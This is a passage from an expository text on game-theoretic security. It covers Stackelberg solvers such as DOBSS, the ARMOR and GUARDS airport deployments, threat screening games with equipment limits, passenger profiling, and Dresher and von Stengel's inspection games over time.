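The factory inspector may also face determined owners, who would gain 4 from a missed violation instead of 1. They obey only if the inspection rate is at least 1/2. If they make up 1% of owners, the inspector should stay at 1/5 and accept their violations, because her average payoff is −0.29, compared with −0.5 if she deters everyone. If they make up 10%, a rate of 1/5 gives −1.1, so she should move to 1/2. As their share grows, the best rate jumps from 1/5 to 1/2 because she is choosing which owners to deter.

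The number of such choices grows rapidly with the number of types and possible attacks. The traditional approach, the Harsanyi transformation, merges the types into a single attacker whose strategy is a complete plan, with one action for each type. Four types who can each attack any of eight terminals have 8⁴ = 4,096 plans, and the method above needs a linear program for each one. Pita, Jain and colleagues note in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

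Their software uses a program called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which keeps the types separate. It has one variable for the probability of each police action. For each attacker type, it also has a yes-or-no variable q for every possible attack, with exactly one set to 1, and a number a for the best payoff that this type can get. The program maximises the police's expected payoff, weighted by the probability of each type, under the following condition for every attack:

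0 ≤ a − (attacker's expected payoff from this attack) ≤ (1 − q) × M

M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality means that no attack can have a payoff above a. If q is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the chosen attack must have a payoff of exactly a and is therefore a best response. If q is 0, the right-hand side is too large to constrain the attack. Suppose the best attack has a payoff of 3 and another has a payoff of 1. The difference of 2 is allowed if the attacker rejects the second attack, but violates the condition if he chooses it.

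The objective multiplies police probabilities by the yes-or-no variables. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve. With four types and eight terminals, it needs only 32 yes-or-no variables. The running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Pita and colleagues tested DOBSS on games with 784 possible police actions, taken from a week of dog patrols at the airport. It handled four types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not get beyond two types in 20 minutes.

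### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Pita and colleagues built DOBSS into ARMOR, which scheduled its first checkpoints in August 2007 and its first dog patrols that November. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints, which risked creating a pattern an attacker could learn.

For checkpoints, the targets are the roads into the airport. The police enter the number of checkpoints, the time slots and the number of days to schedule, and ARMOR builds a new game for each slot. Each attacker type can choose a road or decide not to attack. The payoffs depend on the damage the attacker could do from that road, his capabilities, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch him, which is lower in heavy traffic. According to Perrault and colleagues, airport safety experts supplied the values and ultimately linked them to the number of lives at risk. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker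 may benefit from publicity even if the police catch him.

The attacker types differ in aims and resources, and could include a well-financed terrorist, a smuggler and an amateur. The police required at least four types but kept the actual number secret. They can require a checkpoint at a certain time, forbid one, or ask for at least one within a set of slots.

Pita and colleagues illustrate ARMOR's output with two checkpoints and three locations, of which A and B are valuable and C is not. ARMOR might place the checkpoints at A and B with probability 70%, at A and C with 15%, and at B and C with 15%, so that A and B are each covered 85% of the time and C 30%. It draws one combination at random for each slot and shows it to the officers. If they forbid a checkpoint at C, only the combination of A and B remains. Frequent overrides like this would make the schedule predictable, so the software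 warns officers when they rule out a likely combination or force an unlikely one. The officers also disliked an early version that planned dog patrols in great detail and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events.

The researchers compared ARMOR's policies with spreading patrols evenly at random. On one Friday, three dog teams under ARMOR had an expected payoff of 1.37, while six evenly spread teams had −1.47. Both figures come from the model and assume that the attacker plays a best response, so with equal numbers of teams ARMOR could not have done worse than even spreading. Still, the size of the gap suggests that matching patrols to the value of each terminal can matter more than doubling the number of teams, provided that the experts' payoffs are roughly right.

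The probabilities of the attacker types seem to matter less. In a test with two types, ARMOR's checkpoint probabilities did not change when the probability of one type rose from 10% to 90%. The test did not vary the payoffs.

### GUARDS and attackers who avoid particular checks

ARMOR treats a road or terminal as either covered or uncovered. The TSA had a more complicated problem, with hundreds of security activities at more than 400 airports. In *GUARDS*, Pita, Tambe and colleagues describe an area where officers can screen passengers, screen luggage or patrol the perimeter, but have the staff for only one. If they always choose passenger screening because it works best, an attacker can use a suitcase bomb or come over the fence.

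In GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security), the attacker chooses an area to attack and a set of security activities to circumvent. Each additional activity he circumvents requires more resources, such as time and equipment. The software generates threats from the list of security activities, so airports do not need to list every possible weapon.

DOBSS could not handle the number of combinations, so GUARDS groups together activities that protect the same area and are equally hard to avoid. It calculates how many officers to assign to each group, then picks among the group's activities with equal probability. For ten areas with three identical activities each and five officers, this reduces the defender's options from 142,506 to 1,902. Pita and colleagues solved such cases in about a second, while the version without grouping ran out of memory with more than four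 areas.

Payoffs were harder to collect than at a single airport. The TSA wanted a common standard, so each airport answers set questions about an area, such as how many people an attack might kill, and a formula converts the answers into payoffs. Small details also affected whether staff trusted the results. An early version cut off the decimals in the displayed probabilities, and users who saw totals below 100% thought the system was leaving officers idle. In 2011 the TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport.

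### When the attacker cannot see the policy

All of these systems assume that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues point to a terrorist manual as evidence that attackers gather much of their information from public sources, but a defender often cannot tell whether a given attacker has done so. An attacker who has seen the policy needs to know only his own payoffs, while one who has not must predict it, which requires knowing what the defender wants.

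The same policy can be right whether or not the attacker observes it before attacking. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a security game with an attack on a single target, every defender policy from a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium policy, provided that a team that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set.

The proof begins with an attacker who cannot observe the defender's policy. Coverage cannot influence where he strikes, so the defender wants it where attacks are likely. This leads to the same policies as a zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs, namely those that minimise the value of his best option. Now suppose that a Stackelberg policy left the attacker with a better option than that. The defender could switch to one of the minimising policies, then slightly reduce its coverage of the targets that were most attractive under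 the original policy, so that they stayed the most attractive. Each of them would still have more coverage than before, so the defender would be better off and the original policy could not have been the best one. The condition on schedules is necessary because the defender must be able to remove coverage from one target without changing coverage of the others.

Even if the defender's policy is the same whether or not the attacker can see the coverage, the defender's payoff may differ. In the four-target example, the defender's expected payoff is −0.50 when the attacker can see the coverage. When he cannot, he spreads his attacks over all four targets in equilibrium, and the defender's expected payoff falls to about −1.32.

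The Los Angeles checkpoints meet the condition because each covers a single road, but air marshal schedules do not, because marshals have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but attackers would have to believe he would not intervene in a hijacking.

Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong when one team covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

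| Target | Defender's payoffs (covered, uncovered) | Attacker's payoffs (covered, uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the team always covers targets 1 and 2, an attacker who sees this chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the team covers them only half of the time, targets 1 and 2 are each worth 3.5 to the attacker. With the tie broken in the defender's favour, he attacks target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. The team spends the other half of its time guarding targets that nobody would attack, to keep target 1 attractive. That time is wasted against an attacker who cannot see the policy, and the Nash policy is to always cover targets 1 and 2. If the team could cover target 2 alone, then covering target 2 all the time and target 1 two-thirds of the time would be both a Stackelberg policy and a Nash policy.

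The problem is harder when attackers can hit several targets at once. Suppose an attack on one target would do enormous damage whether or not a guard is present. Posting a guard there is worthwhile if attackers can see the guard, because they will then choose other targets. If they cannot, the guard achieves little there, and the defender does better to protect another target that they are also likely to hit.

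To see how common such conflicts are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With single attacks and schedules of two or three targets, the Stackelberg policy was not a Nash policy in fewer than 6% of games, and this never happened when there were many schedules. Conflicts were much more common with two or three simultaneous attacks. The single-attack result is encouraging for air marshals, who have many possible tours, but randomly drawn payoffs may not resemble those of real flights.

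### Partial and unreliable surveillance

Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker sees the policy with some probability, rather than always or never. If a Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy, it remains an equilibrium choice at any probability. In other games, the best policy can depend on that probability and may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash policy.

In the example with paired targets, even a small chance of surveillance justifies the Stackelberg policy. Moving from half coverage of targets 1 and 2 to full coverage lowers the defender's payoff by 11.5 if the attacker is watching and raises it by 0.5 if he is not. Half coverage is therefore better whenever the chance of observation is above 1/24, or about 4%.

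An attacker may also observe the policy unreliably. Korzhyk and colleagues recount a debate that began in 1995, when the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether committing to a definite action has any value if the follower's view of it is noisy. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice will dismiss contrary evidence as a mistake. The leader can then secretly do something else, so the follower's confidence is no longer justified. Later work found that the leader keeps the advantage of commitment if she commits to a mixed strategy.

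An attacker who watches a random policy for a short time sees only a sample of it, even if he observes every inspection correctly. Suppose the factory owner watches comparable sites for 20 days, takes the share of days with an inspection as the true rate, and violates if it is below 20%. At a true rate of 20%, he sees three or fewer inspections 41% of the time, and the inspector's expected payoff drops to −3.90, worse than in the simultaneous game. Raising the rate to 30% improves her payoff to −1.21. She does best at about 45%, with a payoff of −0.49, so the owner's poor information makes her inspect more than twice as often. A better-informed owner would give less weight to 20 days of evidence. The inspector can also avoid most of this loss by publishing the rate and letting owners check the roulette wheel, which returns her payoff to about −0.2.

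## Screening a crowd with limited equipment

At the Los Angeles checkpoints, police could let most cars pass and still follow their policy. But airport security officers have to screen every passenger in some way, and the most effective equipment cannot handle them all.

The TSA long screened most passengers in much the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* describes its shift towards concentrating on passengers it considers riskier. Its PreCheck programme, for example, offers quicker screening to travellers who submit to a background check. A more ambitious plan, the Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution (DARMS), was to base each passenger's screening on their risk level and their flight. The TSA assigns the risk level from information such as flight history and PreCheck status, and it gives each flight a value for how attractive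 a target it is. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the threat screening game as part of joint work with the TSA on this plan.

### The parts of the game

| Part of the game | Example at an airport |
|---|---|
| Time window | 8:00 to 9:00 |
| Screenee category | High-risk passengers on Flight 1 |
| Attacker type | The risk level that the TSA has given the attacker |
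| Attack method | A non-metallic explosive worn on the body |
| Equipment type | All walk-through metal detectors, with a limit on how many people they can screen per window |
| Team | A metal detector and an X-ray machine used on the same passenger |

A team here is a combination of equipment, and each team has its own probability of detecting each attack method. The defender commits to a random policy for assigning passengers to teams, and the attacker responds by choosing a time window, a passenger category to pose in and an attack method. He can book any flight but cannot change his risk level, so his type limits the categories he can choose.

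Brown and colleagues illustrate the capacity limits with nine passengers, three in each of three categories, and two types of equipment that can each screen six people. Each passenger goes through one type or both. Screening everyone once uses nine of the twelve available screenings, so at most three passengers can go through both.

All passengers in a category who arrive in the same window have the same chance of getting each team. The probability of detecting an attacker who hides in category c and uses method m is therefore a weighted average over the teams:

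x(c, m) = Σₜ E(t, m) × n(c, t) / N(c)

Here E(t, m) is the probability that team t detects method m, n(c, t) is the average number of passengers in category c that the policy sends to team t, and N(c) is the number of passengers in category c.

Suppose the three categories are three flights, all passengers have the same risk level, and there is only one attack method. Each machine detects an attack half the time. If the machines' errors are independent, the two together detect it 75% of the time. The table compares the policy that gives each flight an equal share of the double screenings with the policy that minimises the defender's worst expected loss.

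| Flight | Loss from an undetected attack | Double screenings, equal shares | Expected loss | Double screenings, best policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 of 3 | 4.17 | 2 of 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 of 3 | 3.33 | 1 of 3 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 of 3 | 1.67 | None | 2.00 |

With equal shares, the attacker boards Flight 1 and the defender loses 4.17 on average. The best policy moves Flight 3's double screening to Flight 1, which lowers the loss to 3.33 with the same equipment. The officers still have to pick at random which two passengers on Flight 1 go through both machines.

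The result depends on the machines making independent errors. If two machines missed the same objects, together they would detect only half of the attacks, and double screening would waste capacity.

### The linear program

With more flights, teams and attack methods, the defender needs a computer to find the best policy. Brown and colleagues assume a zero-sum game and use a linear program. For a single time window, the program chooses the numbers n(c, t) so as to

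maximise Σ z(θ) × s(θ)

where z(θ) is the probability of attacker type θ and s(θ) is the defender's expected payoff against that type. The main constraint is

s(θ) ≤ x(c, m) × (payoff if detected) + (1 − x(c, m)) × (payoff if undetected)

for every category c open to type θ and every attack method m. It means that the defender cannot count on a better result than the one the attacker's best option leaves. The program makes s(θ) as large as it can, so s(θ) ends up equal to the lowest of these payoffs. The detection formula above is a second constraint and ties x to the assignment of passengers.

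The remaining constraints ensure that the checkpoint can carry out the policy. A pure strategy for the defender is a full assignment, which lists how many passengers from each category go to each team. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- For each type of equipment, the number of passengers in all the teams that use it cannot exceed its capacity.
- For each category, the numbers sent to the different teams must add up to the number of passengers, so nobody goes unscreened.

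A mixed strategy gives each valid assignment a nonnegative probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The number n(c, t) is the average of the corresponding numbers in the assignments, weighted by their probabilities.

Each window has its own passengers and capacities, so Brown and colleagues solve the windows as separate games. They prove that this gives the best overall policy in their zero-sum setting, assuming that each attacker type makes one attack in every window. With other payoffs, solving the windows separately may not give the best overall policy.

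### Fractions of passengers

The program is linear, but it has a variable for every valid assignment, and there are more than 100 trillion ways to divide even a single category of 150 passengers among ten teams. Brown and colleagues prove that finding the best mixed strategy is NP-hard.

They therefore work with a marginal strategy, which specifies only the average numbers n(c, t). In the example with three categories and three teams, that is nine numbers. The program applies the two conditions above directly to these averages instead of listing assignments, and a computer can solve this version quickly.

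An average can satisfy every limit even though no mixture of real assignments produces it. Suppose an airport has three machines, A, B and C, which can each screen one passenger per window. Two passengers arrive, and each can either go through two of the machines or have only a document check. A marginal strategy might send an average of half a passenger through each pair of machines and the remaining half a passenger to the document check. Each machine belongs to two pairs, so it screens one passenger on average, which is within its capacity.

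No real schedule can do this, because any two pairs have a machine in common. If one passenger uses A and B, only C is free for the other. So at most one passenger per window can go through a pair of machines, but the marginal strategy requires 1.5. If a pair detects 80% of attacks and the document check detects none, the marginal strategy would have a detection rate of 60%, but the airport can achieve only 40%.

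Such conflicts cannot arise if the limits divide into two hierarchies, a structure economists call a bihierarchy. In a hierarchy, any two limits either cover entirely separate assignments or are nested, with one covering every assignment the other covers. If the limits form a bihierarchy, every marginal strategy that respects them is an average of whole assignments. The limits on categories always form a hierarchy, since each passenger belongs to only one category. The limits on equipment often do not, because two machines may share some teams while each also has teams of its own.

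### The Marginal Guided Algorithm

Brown and colleagues deal with this by dividing a machine's capacity in advance. In their example, the first machine's limit applies to "first only" and "both", and the second machine's limit applies to "second only" and "both", so the limits overlap at "both". The overlap disappears if the defender reserves some of the second machine's six places for passengers who use both machines and the rest for those who use only the second.

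Dividing a machine's places badly can rule out the best policy. Suppose the marginal strategy sends an average of 3 passengers to the first machine only, 2.8 to both and 3.2 to the second only. This fills the second machine's 6 places, but the algorithm can reserve only whole places for each group. A split of 3 and 3 leaves too few for passengers sent only to the second machine, and a split of 2 and 4 leaves too few for those sent to both. Dividing the first machine's places into 3 and 3 works, because the strategy uses 3 and 2.8 of them.

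The Marginal Guided Algorithm uses the marginal strategy to choose the divisions:

1. It solves the linear program with averages, ignoring whether whole assignments can produce the answer.
2. It lists the overlaps between equipment limits and starts with those it can remove without excluding the answer. If the answer sends a whole number of passengers to the teams that share two machines, the algorithm reserves exactly that many places. If the machine has at least one place to spare, it rounds both parts up.
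3. For any other overlap, it creates two branches. One rounds the shared part down and the other rounds it up, and the remaining places go to the machine's other teams. Either branch may exclude the original answer.
4. It repeats this until no overlaps remain. Each branch then has limits that whole assignments can always meet.
5. It solves the linear program again, this time allowing any mixture of plans from the different branches.

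The software produces a real schedule by drawing a branch at random, using the probabilities from the last step, and then drawing a whole assignment from that branch's plan.

Mixing branches can recover a policy that every branch excludes on its own. In the example, the defender could split the second machine's places 3 and 3 in 80% of the draws and 2 and 4 in the rest. The averages are then 2.8 and 3.2, as the original plan required.

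The algorithm always returns a policy that the checkpoint can carry out, and the policy is optimal if step 3 is never needed. Brown and colleagues also describe a version that always finds the optimum by trying every possible division, but it takes too long to be practical.

### Tests on random games

Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 random games for each setting. By default, the games had five risk levels, five types of equipment, ten teams, three attack methods and one time window. The defender lost a random amount between 1 and 10 if an attack went undetected, and nothing if it was detected.

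The Marginal Guided Algorithm was compared with column generation, a standard method that starts with a few whole assignments and keeps adding ones that would improve the policy. Column generation was several orders of magnitude slower and gave worse policies, because it often reached the cutoff of 1,000 rounds before finding the best one. The Marginal Guided Algorithm took little longer than the linear program with averages and matched its payoff, which is an upper limit on what any real policy can achieve. It did so even in larger games, where it often had to create several branches.

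A second test compared three ways of grouping passengers: all together, by risk level, and by both risk level and flight. Grouping by both did best for every number of flights. In one game with five flights, the other two methods protected Flight 5 adequately but left Flight 3 vulnerable.

The ranking is unsurprising because extra information cannot hurt the defender in the model. A defender who can consider both risk and flight can still ignore the flight. Only the size of the gain is informative, and that depends on how much the flights differ in value. The payoffs were randomly generated, so these results test the algorithm rather than airport security.

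### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016) extend the game to payoffs that are not zero-sum in *Get Me to My GATE On Time*. They find that solving this version is NP-hard even if the defender can use fractions of passengers.

The proof shows why the problem is hard. Suppose that each attacker type can choose between two flights, and the defender would much prefer an attack on the second. A type will choose the second flight only if every passenger in its category on the first flight is screened by the good machine. Steering a type to the second flight therefore uses a fixed amount of the machine's capacity, and the benefit depends on how common the type is. If the machine can screen ten passengers and the categories contain six, five and five, the defender can steer either the first type or both of the others. If their probabilities are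 40%, 35% and 25%, she should steer the two less common types. This is the knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

To find a good policy, Schlenker and colleagues developed GATE (General-sum Algorithm for Threat screening game Equilibria). It first solves a small game for each attacker type and discards any attack that is never that type's best response, whatever the defender does. It then combines the types into pairs and then larger groups, using only the remaining attacks. In one example with four types and two attacks each, this reduces the number of combinations from 16 to two. GATE also calculates the highest payoff each combination could give the defender, tries the combinations with the highest values first, and uses the Marginal Guided Algorithm to turn the result into whole assignments.

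The basic version was too slow on its own. It did not finish any of the test games, which were 20 random games per setting with 60 to 120 flights. Schlenker and colleagues added a rule that stops the search if 30 more combinations bring no improvement. This faster version took about a tenth as long as a standard exact solver on average, and about a twentieth as long with 120 flights. It solved games with 200 flights in about 40 minutes on average.

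The shortcut does not guarantee an optimal policy, but the losses were fairly small. In games where the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, the defender's average payoff was −0.917 with the shortcut, compared with −0.889 for the exact solver's fractional plan. The shortcut did worse as the games came closer to zero-sum, but the simpler linear program can be used for fully zero-sum games.

### Passengers who arrive in bursts

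Both models assume that the defender knows how many passengers from each category will arrive in each window. Airlines know who is booked on a flight, but they do not know who will come early. If each of a flight's 100 passengers can arrive in any of three hours, there are 5,151 possible combinations of hourly passenger counts. Ten such flights have about 10³⁷.

In *Staying Ahead of the Game*, Mc Carthy, Vayanos and Tambe let the defender change the screening policy in each time window according to how many people have already arrived. If a machine is too busy, passengers can wait until the next window, but each delay lowers the defender's utility. The defender plans for the arrival pattern that most favors the attacker.

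To make the problem manageable, Mc Carthy and colleagues consider only policies in which the share of passengers sent to each team is a weighted sum of the numbers who have arrived so far. They also enforce the capacity limits for a random sample of arrival patterns rather than for all of them. In very small games that they could solve exactly, the resulting policies were within 1.3% of the best ones.

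The researchers compared this method with a plan based on average arrivals, which broke a capacity limit 98% of the time. The new method broke its limits 0.5% of the time. They also tried repairing the older plan by making the extra passengers wait or by sending them to any team with room. Compared with both repaired versions, the new method improved the defender's payoff by more than 50% on average and by more than 100% in the worst case. These percentages also come from random payoffs, but the older plan failed so often because it filled the machines on an average day, which left no capacity when more people arrived.

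Hourly windows also ignore when passengers arrive within the hour. If 60 passengers all arrive in the last half hour, a machine that can screen 60 people an hour will have screened only half of them by the end. In *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Shah, Sinha and colleagues therefore drop the windows and choose a team for each passenger on arrival. The choice depends on the passenger's category, the time, the queue at each machine and the number of people already screened from each category.

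A neural network is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to keep waiting times short in simulated arrivals while staying within a fixed limit on the risk from any passenger. Whenever the network outputs probabilities that would break this limit, the software moves them towards a policy known to be safe until they meet it.

Suppose that a fast team detects 40% of attacks and a slow team detects 90%, and the airport requires at least 60%. It can then send up to 60% of passengers to the fast team. The network's output is 80%, which would detect only half of the attacks. The safe policy is 30%, the middle of the permitted range from 0% to 60%. The software moves from 80% towards 30% and stops at 60%, where detection just meets the requirement.

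This limit matters because the attacker can see the queue too. Under the policy of Shah and colleagues, every passenger faces at least the required level of screening, unlike the lorries that skipped the full sheds in the Calais simulation. During a rush, passengers wait longer, but the attacker's chance of getting through stays within the limit.

Shah and colleagues combined random payoffs with real departure times from a busy airport and compared their method with the older linear program at the same level of risk. Average delays under the linear program were 25% longer on average, and at most twice as long. The advantage shrank with more flights, because overlapping departures produce a steadier stream of passengers and leave less to gain from adapting to each arrival.

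### Congestion and false alarms

The models described so far assume that ordinary passengers turn up however long they have to wait, but some screening systems can deter them. Cen Song and Jun Zhuang have studied this problem by combining queueing theory with game theory. In their models, both attackers and ordinary applicants consider how they will be screened before deciding whether to apply. According to Brown and colleagues, an earlier model by Wang, Song and Zhuang (2015) did not include different types of equipment, categories of people being screened or attack methods. It is therefore less useful for deciding whom to screen with which equipment, but queueing models can show when additional screening would do more harm than good.

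Suppose eight people an hour apply to enter a site, and one officer can check ten an hour on average. Arrivals and checking times vary at random, so each person checked spends an average of 1/(10 − checks per hour) hours waiting and being checked. Almost all applicants are harmless. An attacker gains 5 if he gets in and loses 5 if he is caught, and a check catches him 80% of the time.

To deter the attacker, the officer needs a slightly more than 50% chance of catching him, which means checking just over 62.5% of applicants. That is about five checks an hour, each taking 12 minutes including the wait. Checking everyone would deter no more attackers but would raise that time to 30 minutes. If ordinary applicants will accept only 20 minutes on average, one of the eight applicants each hour would stay away when everyone is checked.

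Checking more people also causes more false alarms. If the officer wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless people he checks, he turns away one every four hours under the first policy and roughly one every three hours under the second. The best policy in this example is to check just enough people to deter the attacker. If attackers were harder to deter, the officer would have to weigh the attacks he prevents against the ordinary applicants he loses.

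An attacker may also want to cause congestion. *Cyber Threat Screening Using a Queuing-Based Game-Theoretic Approach* models a system administrator who screens service requests, some of them from an attacker trying to exhaust the system and inconvenience legitimate users. It combines the threat screening game with the Erlang-B formula, which gives the share of requests that arrive when every server is busy. Suppose a system has two servers and enough traffic to keep one busy if no requests were lost. The system turns away 20% of requests. If an attacker doubles the traffic, it turns away 40%, including some from legitimate users.

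Some models leave out the crowd. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues, 2022) divides security budgets between an outer ring around a stadium, which might have number plate readers, and an inner ring with metal detectors for spectators. The model covers only the flow of contraband and assumes that the cost of each sensor already includes the time spent on harmless visitors. This makes it easier to study how the layers work together, and one version allows attackers to change direction when they see where security has increased. But the model cannot represent the effects of a queue created by stricter checks at one gate. The threat screening game does so at least partly, through its capacity limits.

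### Profiling when attackers choose whom to send

In the threat screening game, an attacker cannot change his risk level. In practice, a terrorist group may be able to get a lower risk level by recruiting someone with a clean record. Profiling can make security worse even when attackers don't game it this way.

Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, study an arrangement that the TSA used with an earlier profiling system called CAPPS. Officers hand-searched everyone the profiler flagged and sent everyone else through a screening machine. They compare this arrangement with screening without profiling on four measures: cost, detection of attackers, reliability of the machine's signals and inconvenience to ordinary passengers. Profiling is better on all four only if the profiler is good enough relative to the machine.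 If the machine is very good, profiling can be worse on all four.

Suppose, for example, that the profiler flags 30% of attackers and 5% of ordinary passengers, and that a hand search always finds a weapon. The machine gives an alarm for 5% of ordinary passengers on its normal setting and 10% on a more sensitive one. Officers search everyone who is flagged or sets off an alarm. With profiling and the normal setting, they search 9.75% of ordinary passengers. The fair comparison is therefore the sensitive setting without profiling, which leads them to search about the same share.

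| | Good machine | Poor machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the machine detects, normal setting | 90% | 50% |
| Attackers the machine detects, sensitive setting | 95% | 59% |
| Attackers caught with profiling and the normal setting | 93% | 65% |
| Attackers caught without profiling, sensitive setting | 95% | 59% |

The profiler catches attackers whom the poor machine would miss. But most of the attackers the profiler flags would have set off the good machine's alarm anyway, so officers with that machine would do better to use the extra searches on passengers who set off a more sensitive machine.

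The outcome also depends on how the airport uses the profile. Cavusoglu and colleagues consider a second arrangement in which flagged and unflagged passengers go through separate machines, each with the best setting for its group. The profile then changes only how sensitive the machine is and no longer sends anyone straight to a search. Under this arrangement, profiling makes the signals more reliable, reduces inconvenience to ordinary passengers and increases overall social welfare, even if the machines are very good.

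Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013), in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, add attackers who manipulate their attributes and behaviour to fool the profiler. They find that with either arrangement, the best use of profiling is at least as good as no profiling on total cost, searches of ordinary passengers and detection of attackers. The benefit grows as the profiler becomes harder to fool. Neither arrangement is better on all three measures.

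This result seems more favourable to profiling than the earlier one, probably because it assumes that the airport has set up the profiler optimally. An airport that can choose how many people to flag can always flag very few, but it loses that protection if it keeps its old settings after attackers have learned to avoid them. In the example with the good machine, detection falls from 93% to 90% if attackers learn to avoid ever being flagged. The airport still searches 9.75% of ordinary passengers, although it could catch the same share of attackers by using the machine alone and searching only 5%.

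Attackers who avoid the profile may also have to use less reliable recruits. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) describes a game, also tested in the laboratory, in which attackers choose which demographic group to recruit from. Recruits from some groups are more likely to carry out the attack if they get past the checkpoint. In equilibrium, defenders tend to search these more reliable groups more often, and attackers tend to send people from the less reliable ones.

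Suppose recruits from group A succeed 80% of the time once past the checkpoint, while those from group B succeed 40% of the time. The defender can search only one group each day, and a search always stops the attack. The calculation is the same as for the two gates. The defender searches group A two-thirds of the time, but the attacker recruits from it only one-third of the time. The defender is right to search group A more often, even though a count of attempts would show twice as many attackers from group B. If the defender switched to searching mainly group B, the attacker would send the more reliable recruits from group A.

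## Spreading a fixed number of inspections over time

An airport checkpoint can use the same machines every day, but an arms-control inspector may have only a few visits for a whole year, so each visit leaves fewer for later. Dresher studied this problem in 1962, and one possible use was verifying a nuclear test ban.

In his game, the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, where m is smaller than n. The inspectee wants to break the rules once, and he sees after each period whether an inspection took place. The inspector catches him if and only if she inspects in the period of the violation.

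### Solving the game one period at a time

Von Stengel generalises the game to an inspectee who intends up to k violations, at most one per period. He gains a reward r from the next violation if it succeeds. If the inspector catches him, he pays a penalty of b × r and the game ends, but he keeps what he gained earlier. The number b is the penalty factor. The game is zero-sum, and v(n, m, k) is its value, meaning the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play optimally. In each period the two sides face this choice, with the inspector's payoffs in the cells:

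| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1, k) | b × r |
| Inspector does not inspect | v(n − 1, m, k) | v(n − 1, m, k − 1) − r |

Three of the cells lead to a shorter game, so the game can be solved backwards from easy cases. If at least as many inspections as periods remain, the inspector inspects in every period, the inspectee obeys, and the value is 0. If no inspections remain, the inspectee violates freely.

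In all other cases both sides randomise, and von Stengel found explicit formulas:

inspection probability = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

v(n, m, k) = −t(n, m, k) / s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. The term t(n, m, k) is the sum, for i from 1 to k, of the reward for the i-th violation times C(n − i, m). With a single inspection, s(n, 1) is n + b, so the inspector inspects with probability 1/(n + b) as long as at least two periods remain.

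In a game with three periods, one inspection, one intended violation, a reward of 1 and a penalty factor of 1, the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability 1/4. If she still has her inspection in period 2, she uses it with probability 1/3, and if she still has it in period 3, she uses it for certain. The value of the game is −C(2, 1)/4 = −1/2.

| Period | Inspection probability if she still has it | Overall chance of inspection in this period | Inspectee's expected payoff from choosing this period |
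|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | 1/4 + 3/4 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 |

The inspector saves her inspection for the last period half of the time because the inspectee can safely wait. Once he has seen the inspection, he can violate without risk. If it has not happened before period 3, he knows it will happen then, and he obeys. An inspector who inspected in each period with probability 1/3 would lose 2/3 on average, because the inspectee would wait until period 3, and two times in three the inspection would already have happened.

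The extra weight on the last period depends on the offender being free to give up. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) recounts how Thomas and Nisgav adapted the game to a smuggler and customs officers with patrol boats. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a version by Sakaguchi in which the offender must carry out his violations. With three nights, one patrol and one compulsory trip, the even spread is optimal, and the smuggler's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Avenhaus and Krieger say they found no real application to customs patrols in the open literature, though they suspect that some are confidential.

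The recursion also keeps the problem small. There are about 206 billion ways to place 12 inspections in 52 weeks, but the recursion only has to solve one case for each combination of weeks left and inspections left, which is fewer than 700 cases.

### Violations that nobody has seen

The payoff table for each period implicitly assumes that, after a period without an inspection, both sides know whether k or k − 1 intended violations remain. In practice, the inspector usually can't tell whether a violation occurred while she was away.

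Von Stengel proved that the inspector doesn't need to know whether she has missed any violations, because the formula for the inspection probability contains n, m and b, but neither k nor the rewards. If the inspectee in the example intends two violations instead of one, the value drops from −1/2 to −3/4, but the inspector should still inspect with probabilities 1/4, 1/3 and 1. Dresher had solved the game for one violation and for as many as possible, but he calculated only the values. Von Stengel thinks Dresher would probably have noticed the pattern if he had also calculated the inspection probabilities.

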